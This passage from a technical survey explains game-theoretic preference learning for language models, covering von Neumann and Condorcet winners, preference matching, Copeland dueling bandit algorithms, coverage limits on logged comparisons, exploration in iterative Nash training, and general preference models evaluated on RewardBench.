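Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the equilibrium is a mix of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If the equilibrium were a single response, that response would have a margin of at least 0 against every other, and without ties it would beat them all. A cycle does not guarantee a mix, because a response outside the cycle may beat every member of it.

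They also estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists when m raters draw random rankings of n responses under the Luce model with bounded weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability falls as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), which is 1/√n for three raters and close to 1/n for a large odd number of raters. They conclude that equilibrium training is likely to preserve minority preferences. As with the cycles in the first section, though, a mix computed from a small panel's majority votes could reflect sampling noise rather than a lasting division of opinion.

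The population is genuinely divided in the example of three rater groups that the previous section took from Munos and colleagues. The groups, or types, have these preferences and are indifferent about the other pairs:

- type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁
- type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃
- type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂

Let the shares of the types be s₁, s₂ and s₃. Indifferent raters split evenly, so y₂ beats y₁ by a margin of s₁, y₁ beats y₃ by s₂, and y₃ beats y₂ by s₃. In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the von Neumann winner gives y₁ weight s₃, y₂ weight s₂ and y₃ weight s₁. The rewards have the same order as the sums of each response's margins, which are s₂ − s₁ for y₁, s₁ − s₃ for y₂ and s₃ − s₂ for y₃.

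| Shares of types 1, 2 and 3 | Equilibrium weights of y₁, y₂ and y₃ | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | 34%, 34%, 32% | y₁ |
| One third each | One third each | All tied |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 34% | y₂ |

Shifting the share of type 1 by two percentage points moves the equilibrium weights by at most two points. The same shift makes the reward-maximizing policy jump from y₁ to y₂, though a KL penalty would make this change more gradual. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the reward-trained policy in the first row would produce y₁ about 38% of the time, y₂ 29% and y₃ 33%.

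Munos and colleagues consider the even mix better aligned with the diversity of preferences, since each type prefers a different response. However, each response's weight equals the share of raters who are indifferent about it, not the share who prefer it. If type 3, which likes y₃, grows at the expense of type 1, then y₁ gains weight and y₃ loses it.

### A 51% favourite and preference matching

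If 51% of raters prefer A to B, the von Neumann winner always produces A, and the other 49% never get the response they want. Some researchers would prefer a policy that matches these shares and produces A 51% of the time. If the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, this preference-matching policy gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its score.

No Condorcet-consistent payoff can achieve this, because a Bradley-Terry population has a Condorcet winner unless the top scores tie. Shi and colleagues prove that payoffs that aren't Condorcet-consistent can't achieve it either. Let π be the target policy over n responses. In a Bradley-Terry population the odds that response i beats response j equal π_i/π_j, so any payoff computed from the preference probability has the form f(π_i/π_j), with a constant C when a response is compared with itself. They require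 f to be smooth, and f and C to be the same for every target and every n.

If π is to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response. Moving a little probability between two responses gives another possible target, for which the same must hold. This forces f to have the form

f(u) = c₁ log u + c₂ + c₃/u

Substituting this back, the payoff of π against response j is a constant plus

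−c₁ log π_j + (C − c₂ + (n − 1)c₃) π_j

This has to be the same for every j and every target, so c₁ = 0 and C = c₂ − (n − 1)c₃. Since C cannot change with n, c₃ must also be 0. The payoff is then constant, and every policy is an equilibrium.

A solution exists if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses to a prompt. The payoff is then −π_j/π_i for different responses and n − 1 for a response against itself. But n is enormous and unknown. Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues achieved preference matching in 2024 by modifying the reward-model objective, so the obstacle is specific to games with these payoffs.

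It is less clear that users would want matching. If users split 80/20 between two responses, a matching policy gives a random user the response they prefer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while always producing the majority's favourite does so 80% of the time. Matching makes more sense when a prompt asks for an opinion or when each user sees several answers.

### Strength of feeling, random answers and the KL penalty

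A vote of 51 to 49 does not show how much each person cares. If the 51 barely prefer A and the 49 find it offensive, B may be the better choice. The same objection applies to the colour example against Bradley-Terry training, since everyone ranks red first or second while two of the five rank blue last, which makes red a reasonable compromise. But the rankings suggest a large gap between red and blue only because two people place green between them. If red and blue were the only options, the same people's preferences would favour blue. Measuring strength of feeling requires other data, such as ratings, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues themselves ask whether choices between pairs are a good way to infer preferences at all.

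Users may also object to receiving answers at random. The policy randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner, in which case any single response would lose to another by a majority vote. Language models already sample their answers, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model before preference training to a "random dictatorship", which picks a person at random and follows that person's first choice, with people who wrote more text more likely to be picked. These points are a weak defence of random answers to factual questions, where different users should get the same correct answer.

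The guarantees also assume that the KL penalty is negligible. A regularized equilibrium gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, including responses outside the Smith set. If the payoff is the win probability and the reference is uniform over A and B, the 51% favourite gets about 52% of the probability at τ = 0.1 and 73% at τ = 0.01. The penalty therefore softens the winner-take-all result, but it pulls the policy towards the reference rather than towards the raters' shares. Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize reward-model training because a KL penalty pulls the policy partway towards an unaligned pretrained model, and the same criticism applies to equilibrium training.

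### Several samples per prompt

A user who can choose among several answers benefits from variety. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, let a model produce k responses to a prompt and count a success when the user likes at least one of them as much as a competitor's single response. With one sample, a von Neumann winner guarantees a win rate of 1/2, the best possible guarantee. They prove that more samples may add almost nothing to it. If a share 1/2 + ε of users prefers A to B, the equilibrium policy always produces A, so k samples are k copies of A. The win rate against a competitor that produces B is then 1/2 + ε for every k.

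The proof uses the usual rule that a tie between identical responses counts as half a win. The paper's formula for the game counts a tie as a full win for the first player. Under that formula, if 51% of users prefer A, the best single-sample policy would choose A only 51% of the time.

The problem arises when the equilibrium is a single response, but extra samples help when it is a mix. In the even cycle of three raters from the first section, two samples from the equilibrium satisfy the user 22/27 (81%) of the time against any single response, compared with 2/3 for one sample.

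Cai and Zheng then construct a policy that uses its samples better. In their game, k + 1 players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that a user strictly prefers that player's single response to the k responses of the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy π. Two steps show that k samples from π win at least k/(k + 1) of the time:

1. Draw k + 1 responses from π. By symmetry, the probability that the user strictly prefers a particular one to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1).
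2. At equilibrium no other policy does better than π against k samples from π, so no competitor wins more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

No method can guarantee more in general. If k + 1 responses are equally good and users pick among them at random, any set of k of them beats the remaining one k/(k + 1) of the time.

Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and a share s of users prefers A. At equilibrium, π produces A with odds (s/(1 − s))^(1/k). With s = 0.51 and k = 2, π produces A 50.5% of the time, and two samples from π satisfy the user 87.5% of the time against either response. Two samples from the von Neumann winner, which always produces A, satisfy the user 51% of the time against B. In general, two samples from π are guaranteed to satisfy the user at least 2/3 of the time.

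When the user sees only one answer, a policy built for k samples guarantees a win probability of only 1/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for k = 2, whereas the von Neumann winner guarantees 1/2. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models. They also assume that users, or a program acting for them, reliably pick the best of the k responses, but acknowledge that users may not want to read a long list and that automatic selectors make mistakes.

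## Finding a winner from noisy comparisons: dueling bandits and logged data

The calculations so far assumed that the preference probabilities were known. In practice, a learner observes only noisy individual comparisons and must use them to decide which option or mix of options to produce. Some learners can choose what to compare next, as a search engine can when it tests rankings on live users, while others have only a fixed log of past comparisons.

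### Regret in the dueling bandit

In each round of the dueling bandit the learner picks two of K options, possibly the same option twice, and sees one winner. The probability that one option beats another is fixed but unknown. Regret adds up what the learner loses by not playing the best options, so a good algorithm's regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The loss in a round depends on the target:

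- For a Condorcet winner, the loss is the average margin by which that winner beats the two chosen options. Without a Condorcet winner it is undefined.
- For a Copeland winner, each option's score is the share of the other options that it beats. The loss is the average shortfall of the two chosen options from the highest score.
- For a von Neumann winner, the learner's choices over all rounds face the best single option picked with hindsight. The regret is that option's total margin, averaged over the two choices in each round.

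Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann version and note that it matches the Condorcet version, up to constant factors, when a Condorcet winner exists. In the running example, where a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.7 and c beats a with 0.9, the Copeland and von Neumann versions disagree sharply:

| What the learner plays | Copeland regret per round | Von Neumann regret per round |
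|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always c | 0 | 0.40 |
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0.13 |
| The mix 2/7 a, 4/7 b, 1/7 c | 0 | 0 |

All three options are Copeland winners, so the learner could produce a forever without any Copeland regret.

### Why algorithms built for a Condorcet winner can fail

Many algorithms find a Condorcet winner by elimination, which is fast but relies on one existing. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) gives an example with four options. Option 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6. The others form a cycle in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each with probability 0.9.

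Large majorities are cheap to confirm. The number of comparisons needed to confirm a majority p is proportional to 1/d(p), where

d(p) = p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))

is the KL divergence between the comparison and a coin flip. Since d(0.9) is 0.37 and d(0.6) is 0.020, confirming a 90% majority takes about one eighteenth as many comparisons as confirming a 60% majority. An efficient Condorcet algorithm therefore compares 2, 3 and 4 with one another. Each loses to another option, so none is the Condorcet winner, and option 1 wins by default.

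Now suppose instead that options 2, 3 and 4 each beat option 1 with probability 0.6. Comparisons among 2, 3 and 4 have the same probabilities as before, so an algorithm that does not assume a Condorcet winner has to compare option 1 with the others many times to tell the two cases apart.

### Copeland Confidence Bound

Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, a paper that first appeared in 2015, propose two algorithms that need no Condorcet winner. Earlier methods of this generality compared every pair about log T times, so their regret grew as K² log T. Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) cuts the part that grows with T to K log T. In round t it proceeds as follows:

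1. For each pair that it has compared n times, it computes the observed win rate plus and minus √(α ln t / n), where α is a constant above 1/2. This gives a confidence interval for the true probability.
2. For each option, it counts the opponents that the option might beat, meaning those for which the upper end of the interval is at least 1/2. It picks a candidate with the highest count, usually one that has also stood up well in earlier rounds.
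3. It picks an opponent that might still beat the candidate, as long as the matter is unsettled. It often restricts the search to opponents that have confidently beaten the candidate before, because they are the likeliest to disqualify it.
4. If every comparison with the candidate is settled, the candidate plays itself. Once the candidate is a true Copeland winner, these rounds add no regret.

The intervals widen slowly as t grows, so the algorithm returns to old comparisons from time to time.

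Step 3 reduces the number of comparisons. Suppose there are 100 options and the Copeland winner loses to two others. Any option with three confirmed losses cannot be a Copeland winner, so the learner needs only three opponents to rule it out instead of 99. CCB keeps a list of such opponents for each option. If each Copeland winner has L losses, the lists for all other options eventually settle at L + 1 opponents each. After that, the number of comparisons needed to rule out each option again is proportional to log T instead of K log T.

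If there are C Copeland winners and no exact ties, the expected regret is at most of order

(K² + (C + L) K ln T) / Δ²

where Δ is roughly the smallest distance from 1/2 among the comparisons that decide who the winners are. Two weak options may be almost evenly matched without affecting Δ. This matters a great deal in the search data described below. Using the closest pair of all instead would make the bound about 1,400 times larger for the full set of 136 rankers.

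The K² term comes from building the lists, and it dominates when there are many options. Ignoring constants, with 200 options it exceeds K ln T until T reaches e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷ rounds.

### Scalable Copeland Bandits

The second algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), removes the K² term by turning the problem into an ordinary bandit, in which each option gives a noisy numerical reward. To draw a reward for an option, SCB picks a random opponent and compares the two until it is clear which one usually wins. The reward is 1 if the option is the usual winner and 0 if it is not, so its average is the option's Copeland score. An ordinary elimination algorithm then drops options whose scores are too low with high confidence.

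SCB runs in phases of 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on rounds, so it does not need to know T in advance. In each phase it searches for a winner again, with a smaller permitted chance of error, and plays that winner against itself for the remaining rounds.

The search takes few comparisons because few options can have nearly perfect scores. At most 2d + 1 options can lose to d or fewer others. Let D be a group of such options. Every pair in D produces one loss, which makes |D|(|D| − 1)/2 losses, but the members have at most d|D| losses between them, so |D| is at most 2d + 1. Options that lose to many others can be ruled out quickly by comparing them with random opponents.

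SCB's expected regret is of order K(L + log K) log T / Δ_min², where Δ_min is the distance from 1/2 of the win probability in the most evenly matched pair. SCB is simpler than CCB, but its regret depends on this pair even when neither option is a contender. If SCB draws two mediocre options that are almost tied, it may need many comparisons to find out which is better, although the answer doesn't affect which option is the overall winner. CCB can leave such a pair unresolved.

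### The least regret any algorithm can have

Komiyama and colleagues ask how far these bounds are from the best possible. They consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference table without ties. Such an algorithm must collect enough evidence that some option i is a Copeland winner to reduce the chance of error to about 1/T.

The option i could fail to be a winner if some of its apparent wins were really losses, or if some rival's apparent losses were really wins. For every set of pairs whose reversal would dethrone i, the algorithm must gather enough evidence against that reversal:

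sum over pairs in the set of (expected number of comparisons × d(p)) ≥ log T, up to lower-order terms

where p is the true probability for each pair. Minimizing regret subject to all these constraints is a linear program. If its value for the cheapest winner is C*, no algorithm of this kind can have regret much below C* log T.

Their algorithm CW-RMED reaches this limit, provided the linear program has a unique solution. It solves the program with its current estimates and makes any comparisons that haven't yet been made the required number of times. When all of them have, it compares the estimated winner with itself. However, the program has exponentially many constraints, and the known polynomial-time method for solving it is slow in practice.

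A variant, ECW-RMED, checks stricter conditions, which takes little more computation than sorting. It confirms all the candidate's wins and checks that each rival has at least as many losses as the candidate. If there are two or more Copeland winners, its bound has the same constant as CW-RMED's. If there is only one, the constant can be more than 100 times larger, as in a five-option example built by Komiyama and colleagues.

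On random sets of 16 search rankers, the constants that multiply log T in the regret guarantees averaged 670 for the optimal algorithm, 730 for ECW-RMED and 880,000 for CCB. CCB's actual performance is much closer to that of the other two.

### Results on search rankings without a Condorcet winner

Both papers test their algorithms on the 136 search rankers from Dudík and colleagues' study of Condorcet winners. Each ranker orders documents by one feature, such as PageRank, and the relevance labels come from a public Microsoft dataset. To compare two rankers, Zoghi and colleagues merged the two ranked lists, let a simulated user click on the results, and inferred a preference for one ranker from the clicks. They repeated this 400,000 times for every pair to estimate a table of probabilities. The bandit experiments drew their comparisons from this table.

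The full table had a Condorcet winner when simulated users stopped early or clicked perfectly, but not when they kept reading to learn about several sides of a topic. In tables drawn from this last kind of user, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped only 51% of the time, so the choice of target also mattered in practice.

With five rankers and no Condorcet winner, CCB had the lowest regret of the six algorithms that Zoghi and colleagues compared. The regret of RUCB, which assumes a Condorcet winner, grew in proportion to T because it kept choosing suboptimal rankers. When there was a Condorcet winner, CCB still did slightly better than RUCB. On an artificial problem with 500 options, SCB had far lower regret than CCB.

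Komiyama and colleagues ran experiments with 16 and 64 rankers. With 16 rankers and no Condorcet winner, the regret of ECW-RMED was less than a third of CCB's. Their earlier algorithm for the Condorcet problem had the lowest regret when a Condorcet winner existed, but a large regret when none did. They left out tables in which any pair was almost tied (a preference probability within 0.005 of 1/2 for 16 rankers). That probably makes the problem easier than a random draw of real rankers would be, since near ties make the bounds large.

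### Dueling bandits with context

In most applications the best option depends on the situation, such as the query and perhaps the user for a search engine, or the prompt for a language model. Dudík and colleagues call this information the context. Instead of single options, they compare policies, each of which maps a context to one option. The learner has a large set Π of policies, and a von Neumann winner is a mix of them, with win rates averaged over contexts.

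Treating each policy as an option in an ordinary dueling bandit would give regret that grows at least in proportion to the number of policies. Dudík and colleagues reduce this dependence to a logarithmic one by running two copies of the bandit algorithm EXP4.P against each other. EXP4.P earns a total reward close to that of the best policy in Π even if an adversary chooses the rewards. In each round one copy picks option x, the other picks option y, and the two options duel. The first copy receives +1 if x wins and −1 if it loses, and the second copy receives the opposite.

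A short argument shows why this works. Let S be the first copy's total reward, so the second copy's total is −S, and let R be the most by which either copy falls short of the best policy. Leaving aside the noise in single duels, any fixed policy would have

- a total margin of at most S + R against the second copy's choices
- a total margin of at most −S + R against the first copy's choices

The two limits add to 2R because S cancels. The von Neumann regret is half that sum, so it is at most R. For EXP4.P, R is of order √(KT ln(|Π|/δ)), where δ is the allowed failure probability. Squaring the number of policies raises the bound by a factor of only about √2.

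The copies must store a weight for every policy, which is impossible if Π contains, say, every decision tree of a certain size. Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms avoid this by using a classification oracle, which takes the loss of each option in each recorded context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. An ordinary classifier can approximate this oracle.

Both algorithms start by comparing uniformly random pairs for m rounds. In each round, they record K²r for the compared pair, where r is the outcome (+1 or −1), and 0 for every other pair. Each pair is drawn with probability 1/K², so the record equals the true margin on average. They then look for an equilibrium of the estimated game, in which only a policy's choices on the m recorded contexts matter.

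SparringFPL again sets two copies of an algorithm against each other. In each step, each copy plays the policy that would have done best against the other's past choices, after adding random noise. ProjectedGD improves one player's mix by small gradient steps while the opponent always plays its best reply. After every step, it moves the result back to the nearest achievable mix of policies. Both output the average over all steps. Writing Ψ for ln(|Π|/δ), the bounds up to constants are:

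| Algorithm | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparring EXP4.P | K^(1/2) T^(1/2) Ψ^(1/2) | Time and memory proportional to the number of policies |
| SparringFPL | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) Ψ^(1/3) | K^(10/3) T^(4/3) Ψ^(−1/3) oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) Ψ^(1/3) | K^(16/3) T^(4/3) Ψ^(−4/3) oracle calls |

ProjectedGD needs fewer oracle calls when K is much smaller than √Ψ. Either way the number is large, since T^(4/3) is 100 million for a million rounds. Each call trains a classifier.

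Every bound in the table also grows with K, the number of options. For a language model, K is the number of possible responses, so theory for these models replaces K with measures of how well the data cover the responses that matter.

### Logged comparisons and the missing opponent

Developers often train on a fixed set of comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. Such data contain little information about responses that the reference policy rarely produces. A standard measure of how well the data cover a policy π is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π. If π always gives an answer that the reference policy gives half the time, the average is 2.

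If a Bradley-Terry reward explains the preferences, the data only need to cover the target policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* for an algorithm that changes one line of DPO. The amount of data the algorithm needs to compete with a policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient, not on how well the data cover other policies.

They also prove that no algorithm can do the same for general preferences. They construct two worlds that differ only in the raters' preferences. In both, the data cover a von Neumann winner with a coefficient of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of the two sets of preferences is correct. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the worlds. The duality gap is twice the margin by which the strongest opponent beats a policy, so a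 gap of 1/8 means that the opponent wins about 53% of the time.

A small example, different from theirs, shows the cause. The reference policy produces a half the time, b half the time, and never c. Raters are evenly split between a and b.

- In world 1, a beats c with probability 0.75, and c always beats b. Always producing a is a von Neumann winner.
- In world 2, b beats c with probability 0.75, and c always beats a. Always producing b is a von Neumann winner.

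The log contains only comparisons between a and b, which each response wins half the time, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two worlds. The safest policy produces each response a third of the time, but in either world some response still beats it 58% of the time. A policy's quality in a game depends on its strongest opponent, and the log has no comparisons with c.

Unilateral coverage, one sufficient condition, requires the data to cover every pair of a response from the von Neumann winner and a response from any other policy. Huang and colleagues assume somewhat less coverage. Their algorithm first fits a general preference model to the logged data. It then updates the policy repeatedly, each time rewarding responses that the model predicts will beat the current policy, and outputs an even mix of all the versions of the policy.

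Each update has a penalty that combines the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster when a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty alone can let a response become about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as under the reference policy. The combined penalty is meant to keep this ratio below about 11.

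The resulting duality gap is at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks as C/√n, where n is the number of logged comparisons and C limits the chi-squared distance from the reference policy. The other is how much better the learned policy's strongest opponent does against it than the strongest opponent within that distance does. The guarantee is therefore useful if, for every policy, the data cover an opponent that is nearly the strongest. In the example above, c is the strongest opponent in one of the worlds, and no finite C includes it.

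The proof assumes that the learner's set of preference models contains the true one and that its set of policies contains the exact result of every update. Huang and colleagues tested only the version for Bradley-Terry preferences, in experiments on text summarization.

### Exploration in iterative Nash training

A developer who can collect new comparisons during training could fill such gaps, but sampling from the current policy may never fill them. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen with INPO in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. INPO is a self-play method that compares pairs of its own responses and updates the policy after each round. It targets the regularized equilibrium, where a KL penalty with weight τ discourages both players from moving away from the reference policy.

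Their example has three responses. Raters always prefer a to b and b to c, and split evenly between a and c. The reference policy produces a and c with probability ε = e^(−1/(4τ)) each, and otherwise b. As long as INPO draws only b, it compares b with itself and learns nothing, so the policy can stay where it started. If INPO draws n pairs per round and 4n(T + 1) is at most δe^(1/(4τ)), it draws only b in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. For τ = 0.01, there is at least a 95% chance that it learns nothing from its first 900 million pairs.

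The responses it misses matter, because a response that is extremely rare under the reference policy can still dominate the regularized equilibrium when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.01, that equilibrium produces a about 78% of the time, c 21% and b 1%. This example contains no cycle, so the difficulty comes from the rarity of a, not from intransitive preferences.

Their remedy, ENPO, adds an explorer policy to each round:

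1. It collects pairs in which one response comes from an earlier version of the policy and the other from the explorer. It estimates how often each response beats the current policy by comparing it with fresh samples.
2. It updates the policy towards the responses that win, with an added term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to its own recent samples. This keeps the new policy close to the previous one.
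3. It chooses the next explorer by looking for responses on which the updated policy could still disagree strongly with some alternative policy, given how tightly the existing data limit that disagreement.

The explorer's score works like an exploration bonus because it is large where data are scarce. ENPO's regret grows as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/τ. Nan and colleagues also propose a variant, BENPO, which fits an explicit preference model, solves the estimated game exactly and searches for the most uncertain response to each prompt. Its duality gaps sum to at most order d log(T|𝒫|/δ)/τ, where 𝒫 is the set of candidate preference models and d measures how hard they are to tell apart.

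They compare these bounds with those of Ye and colleagues (2024), Wu and colleagues (2025), Nayak and colleagues (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2026). None of these results assumes a Condorcet winner:

| Method | Growth with T | Exponential in 1/τ? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | √T | No | Preference model and exact game solver |
| Wu and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | log T | Yes | Exact game solver |
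| Nayak and colleagues | log T | No | Exact game solver and linear model |
| ENPO | √T | No | Search over policies |
| BENPO | log T | No | Preference model and exact game solver |

The number of rounds understates how much data ENPO needs, because round t uses about t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to reduce the number of comparisons.

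For language models they replace the search for an explorer with a cheap approximation, so the bound no longer applies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, they measured win rates adjusted for the judge's liking for long answers:

| Step size | INPO | ENPO approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
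| Eight times the default | 30.2% | 58.3% |

The untrained model scored 34.8%. The approximation was no better than INPO at the default step size, but it did better at larger step sizes, where INPO's performance collapsed. Much of that gain could come from the term that keeps the policy near its previous version, not from exploration. The training feedback came from a reward model, so it contained no cyclic preferences.

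## Preference models that can represent cycles

Training towards a von Neumann winner takes far more comparisons than people can make, so developers fit a model to human choices and use it to predict which response would win in new pairs. A Bradley-Terry model can do this, but its predictions never contain a cycle. A general preference model estimates P(y beats y') from both responses together, so it can represent cycles in the raters' choices.

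### Networks that read both responses

In the simplest design, a language model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the log-odds that the first response is better, so its preferences don't have to be transitive. To compare text summaries, Munos and colleagues told the model it was an expert rater, showed it the text and two summaries, and asked for the number of the better one.

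Comparing responses in pairs takes more compute than scoring each one with a reward model. K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs, so comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 passes through the network, while a reward model needs 64.

When a preference model reads two responses together, its answer depends on which comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace this to the architecture in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. A language model encodes each word's position, and later words can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, so swapping the responses changes the computation. Developers shuffle the order in training, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

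The order of the responses can have a large effect. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a model that judges pairs, scored 75.8% on one instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. A model that always chose the same position would get two scores that add up to 100%. RRM-7B's add up to 105.4%, so on this benchmark it did little more than choose by position. Other models were much less sensitive to order. One trained with randomized order varied by 1.3 points on average across six benchmarks, compared with 22 for RRM-7B.

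Developers can remove the asymmetry by querying the model in both orders and using half the difference between the two log-odds. The probabilities for the two orders then sum to 1, as the Smith-set guarantee of Shi and colleagues requires, but this doubles the number of forward passes.

Presentation order matters most when two responses are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models judge pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that these reversals do little harm to a ranking, because the preference within a close pair is nearly even anyway. Reversals matter more for an equilibrium policy, because reversing one close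 comparison can sharply change its mix, as the running example showed.

Order effects can also look like cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports that GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if swapping the order changed the verdict, and found no strict cycles for any judge on either set of texts. Every violation of transitivity involved a tie, usually because A tied with B and B with C while A and C did not tie. A judge that sees each pair only once has to turn such ties into wins, and some of those wins will form cycles.

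### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid both drawbacks with the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads one response at a time, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a single score. In the smallest version, each response y has a vector v with two coordinates, and

s(y beats y') = v₁v'₂ − v₂v'₁

is the log-odds that y beats y'. Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. K responses need K passes, and the arithmetic that combines the vectors costs almost nothing.

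In matrix notation, s is the inner product of Rv and v', where R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) and rotates a vector by 90 degrees. R is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is its negative. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trace this form to an older generalization of expected utility theory that allows intransitive preferences.

Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which puts the responses on a circle. The score is then the sine of the counterclockwise angle from y to y', so each response beats everything up to 180 degrees ahead of it and loses to the rest. If A, B and C are spaced 120 degrees apart counterclockwise, each scores sin 120° = 0.866 against the next. The logistic function turns this score into a win probability of about 70%, so A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Game theorists call this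 one-plane model the disc game.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r(y), 1), which gives s = r(y) − r(y'). These vectors don't have length 1, so the normalized model with one plane can only approximate Bradley-Terry. It does this by placing all responses on a short arc, where the sine of an angle is nearly equal to the angle.

The full model gives each response 2k coordinates, which form k separate planes, and adds up the planes' scores:

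s(y beats y') = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ_k s_k

A small extra network computes the non-negative scales λ from the prompt alone, so the model can weight the planes differently for different prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planes could capture qualities such as helpfulness or style. If all the scales for a prompt are close to zero, the model predicts a near tie for every pair of responses.

The scales also limit how strong a preference can be. With one plane, unit vectors and a scale of 1, every predicted probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In training, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by 0.1, which lets the model predict nearly certain wins.

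### What the vectors can represent

The main theorem is that vectors of this kind can reproduce any finite table of log-odds in which swapping two responses flips the sign. In the proof, each response i has its own plane, where its coordinates are (1, 0). In the plane of any other response j, i has coordinates (0, h), where h is half the log-odds that j beats i. When i and j are compared, each of their two planes contributes half the log-odds that i beats j, and all other planes contribute zero.

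A second theorem shows that when the number of responses is even, half as many planes are enough, or one for every two responses. Both theorems allow vectors of any length, in which case three responses need only one plane.

With unit vectors, a single plane can't represent the running example, whose log-odds are 0.41 for a over b, 0.85 for b over c and 2.20 for c over a. If three unit vectors in one plane form a cycle, the angles between neighbours add up to 360 degrees. Subtracting each angle from 180 degrees gives the angles of a triangle, which have the same sines. The log-odds are proportional to these sines, so by the law of sines they are also proportional to the triangle's sides, and none can exceed the sum of the other two. In the example, 2.20 is more than 0.41 + 0.85, so no choice of scale makes the model fit.

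A second plane solves the problem. The vectors can then have different lengths in the first plane, and their components in the second can bring each total length to 1. These components don't affect any score if they all point the same way.

If a mix of responses has an average vector of zero, its average score against every response is zero, so the mix is an equilibrium. In the running example, it is the equilibrium from the third section for the log-odds payoff.

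The theorem guarantees an exact fit only if the number of planes grows with the number of responses. Zhang and colleagues use one to four planes, although a language model can write an enormous number of responses to a prompt. Whether so few planes can capture real preferences is an empirical question.

### Accuracy on constructed cycles and on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI ratings of several responses to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They labelled A as better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples.

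GPM scored 100% on all four, and the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same datasets. No rater made these choices, since the criterion changed from pair to pair by design. The result therefore shows that the network can learn a cycle built into the labels, but it doesn't show that the network can find cycles in human choices.

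No reward can order more than two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly, so the highest possible score on this test is 66.7% if it covers all three pairs equally often. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that limit on three of the four datasets, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess.

The second test was RewardBench, a benchmark on which a model must pick the better of two responses to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 80,000 comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B-it (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion). With Gemma, the best GPM scored 82.29%, against 74.85% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama, it scored 91.90%, against 90.56%.

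Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, later retrained both kinds of model from scratch on a version of the same data:

| Base model | Preference model | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Bradley-Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% |
| 2B | GPM, one plane | 80.33% | 80.99% |
| 2B | GPM, two planes | 80.43% | 80.79% |
| 2B | GPM, three planes | 82.29% | not tested |
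| 8B | Bradley-Terry | 90.56% | 90.46% |
| 8B | GPM, one plane | 91.37% | 91.14% |
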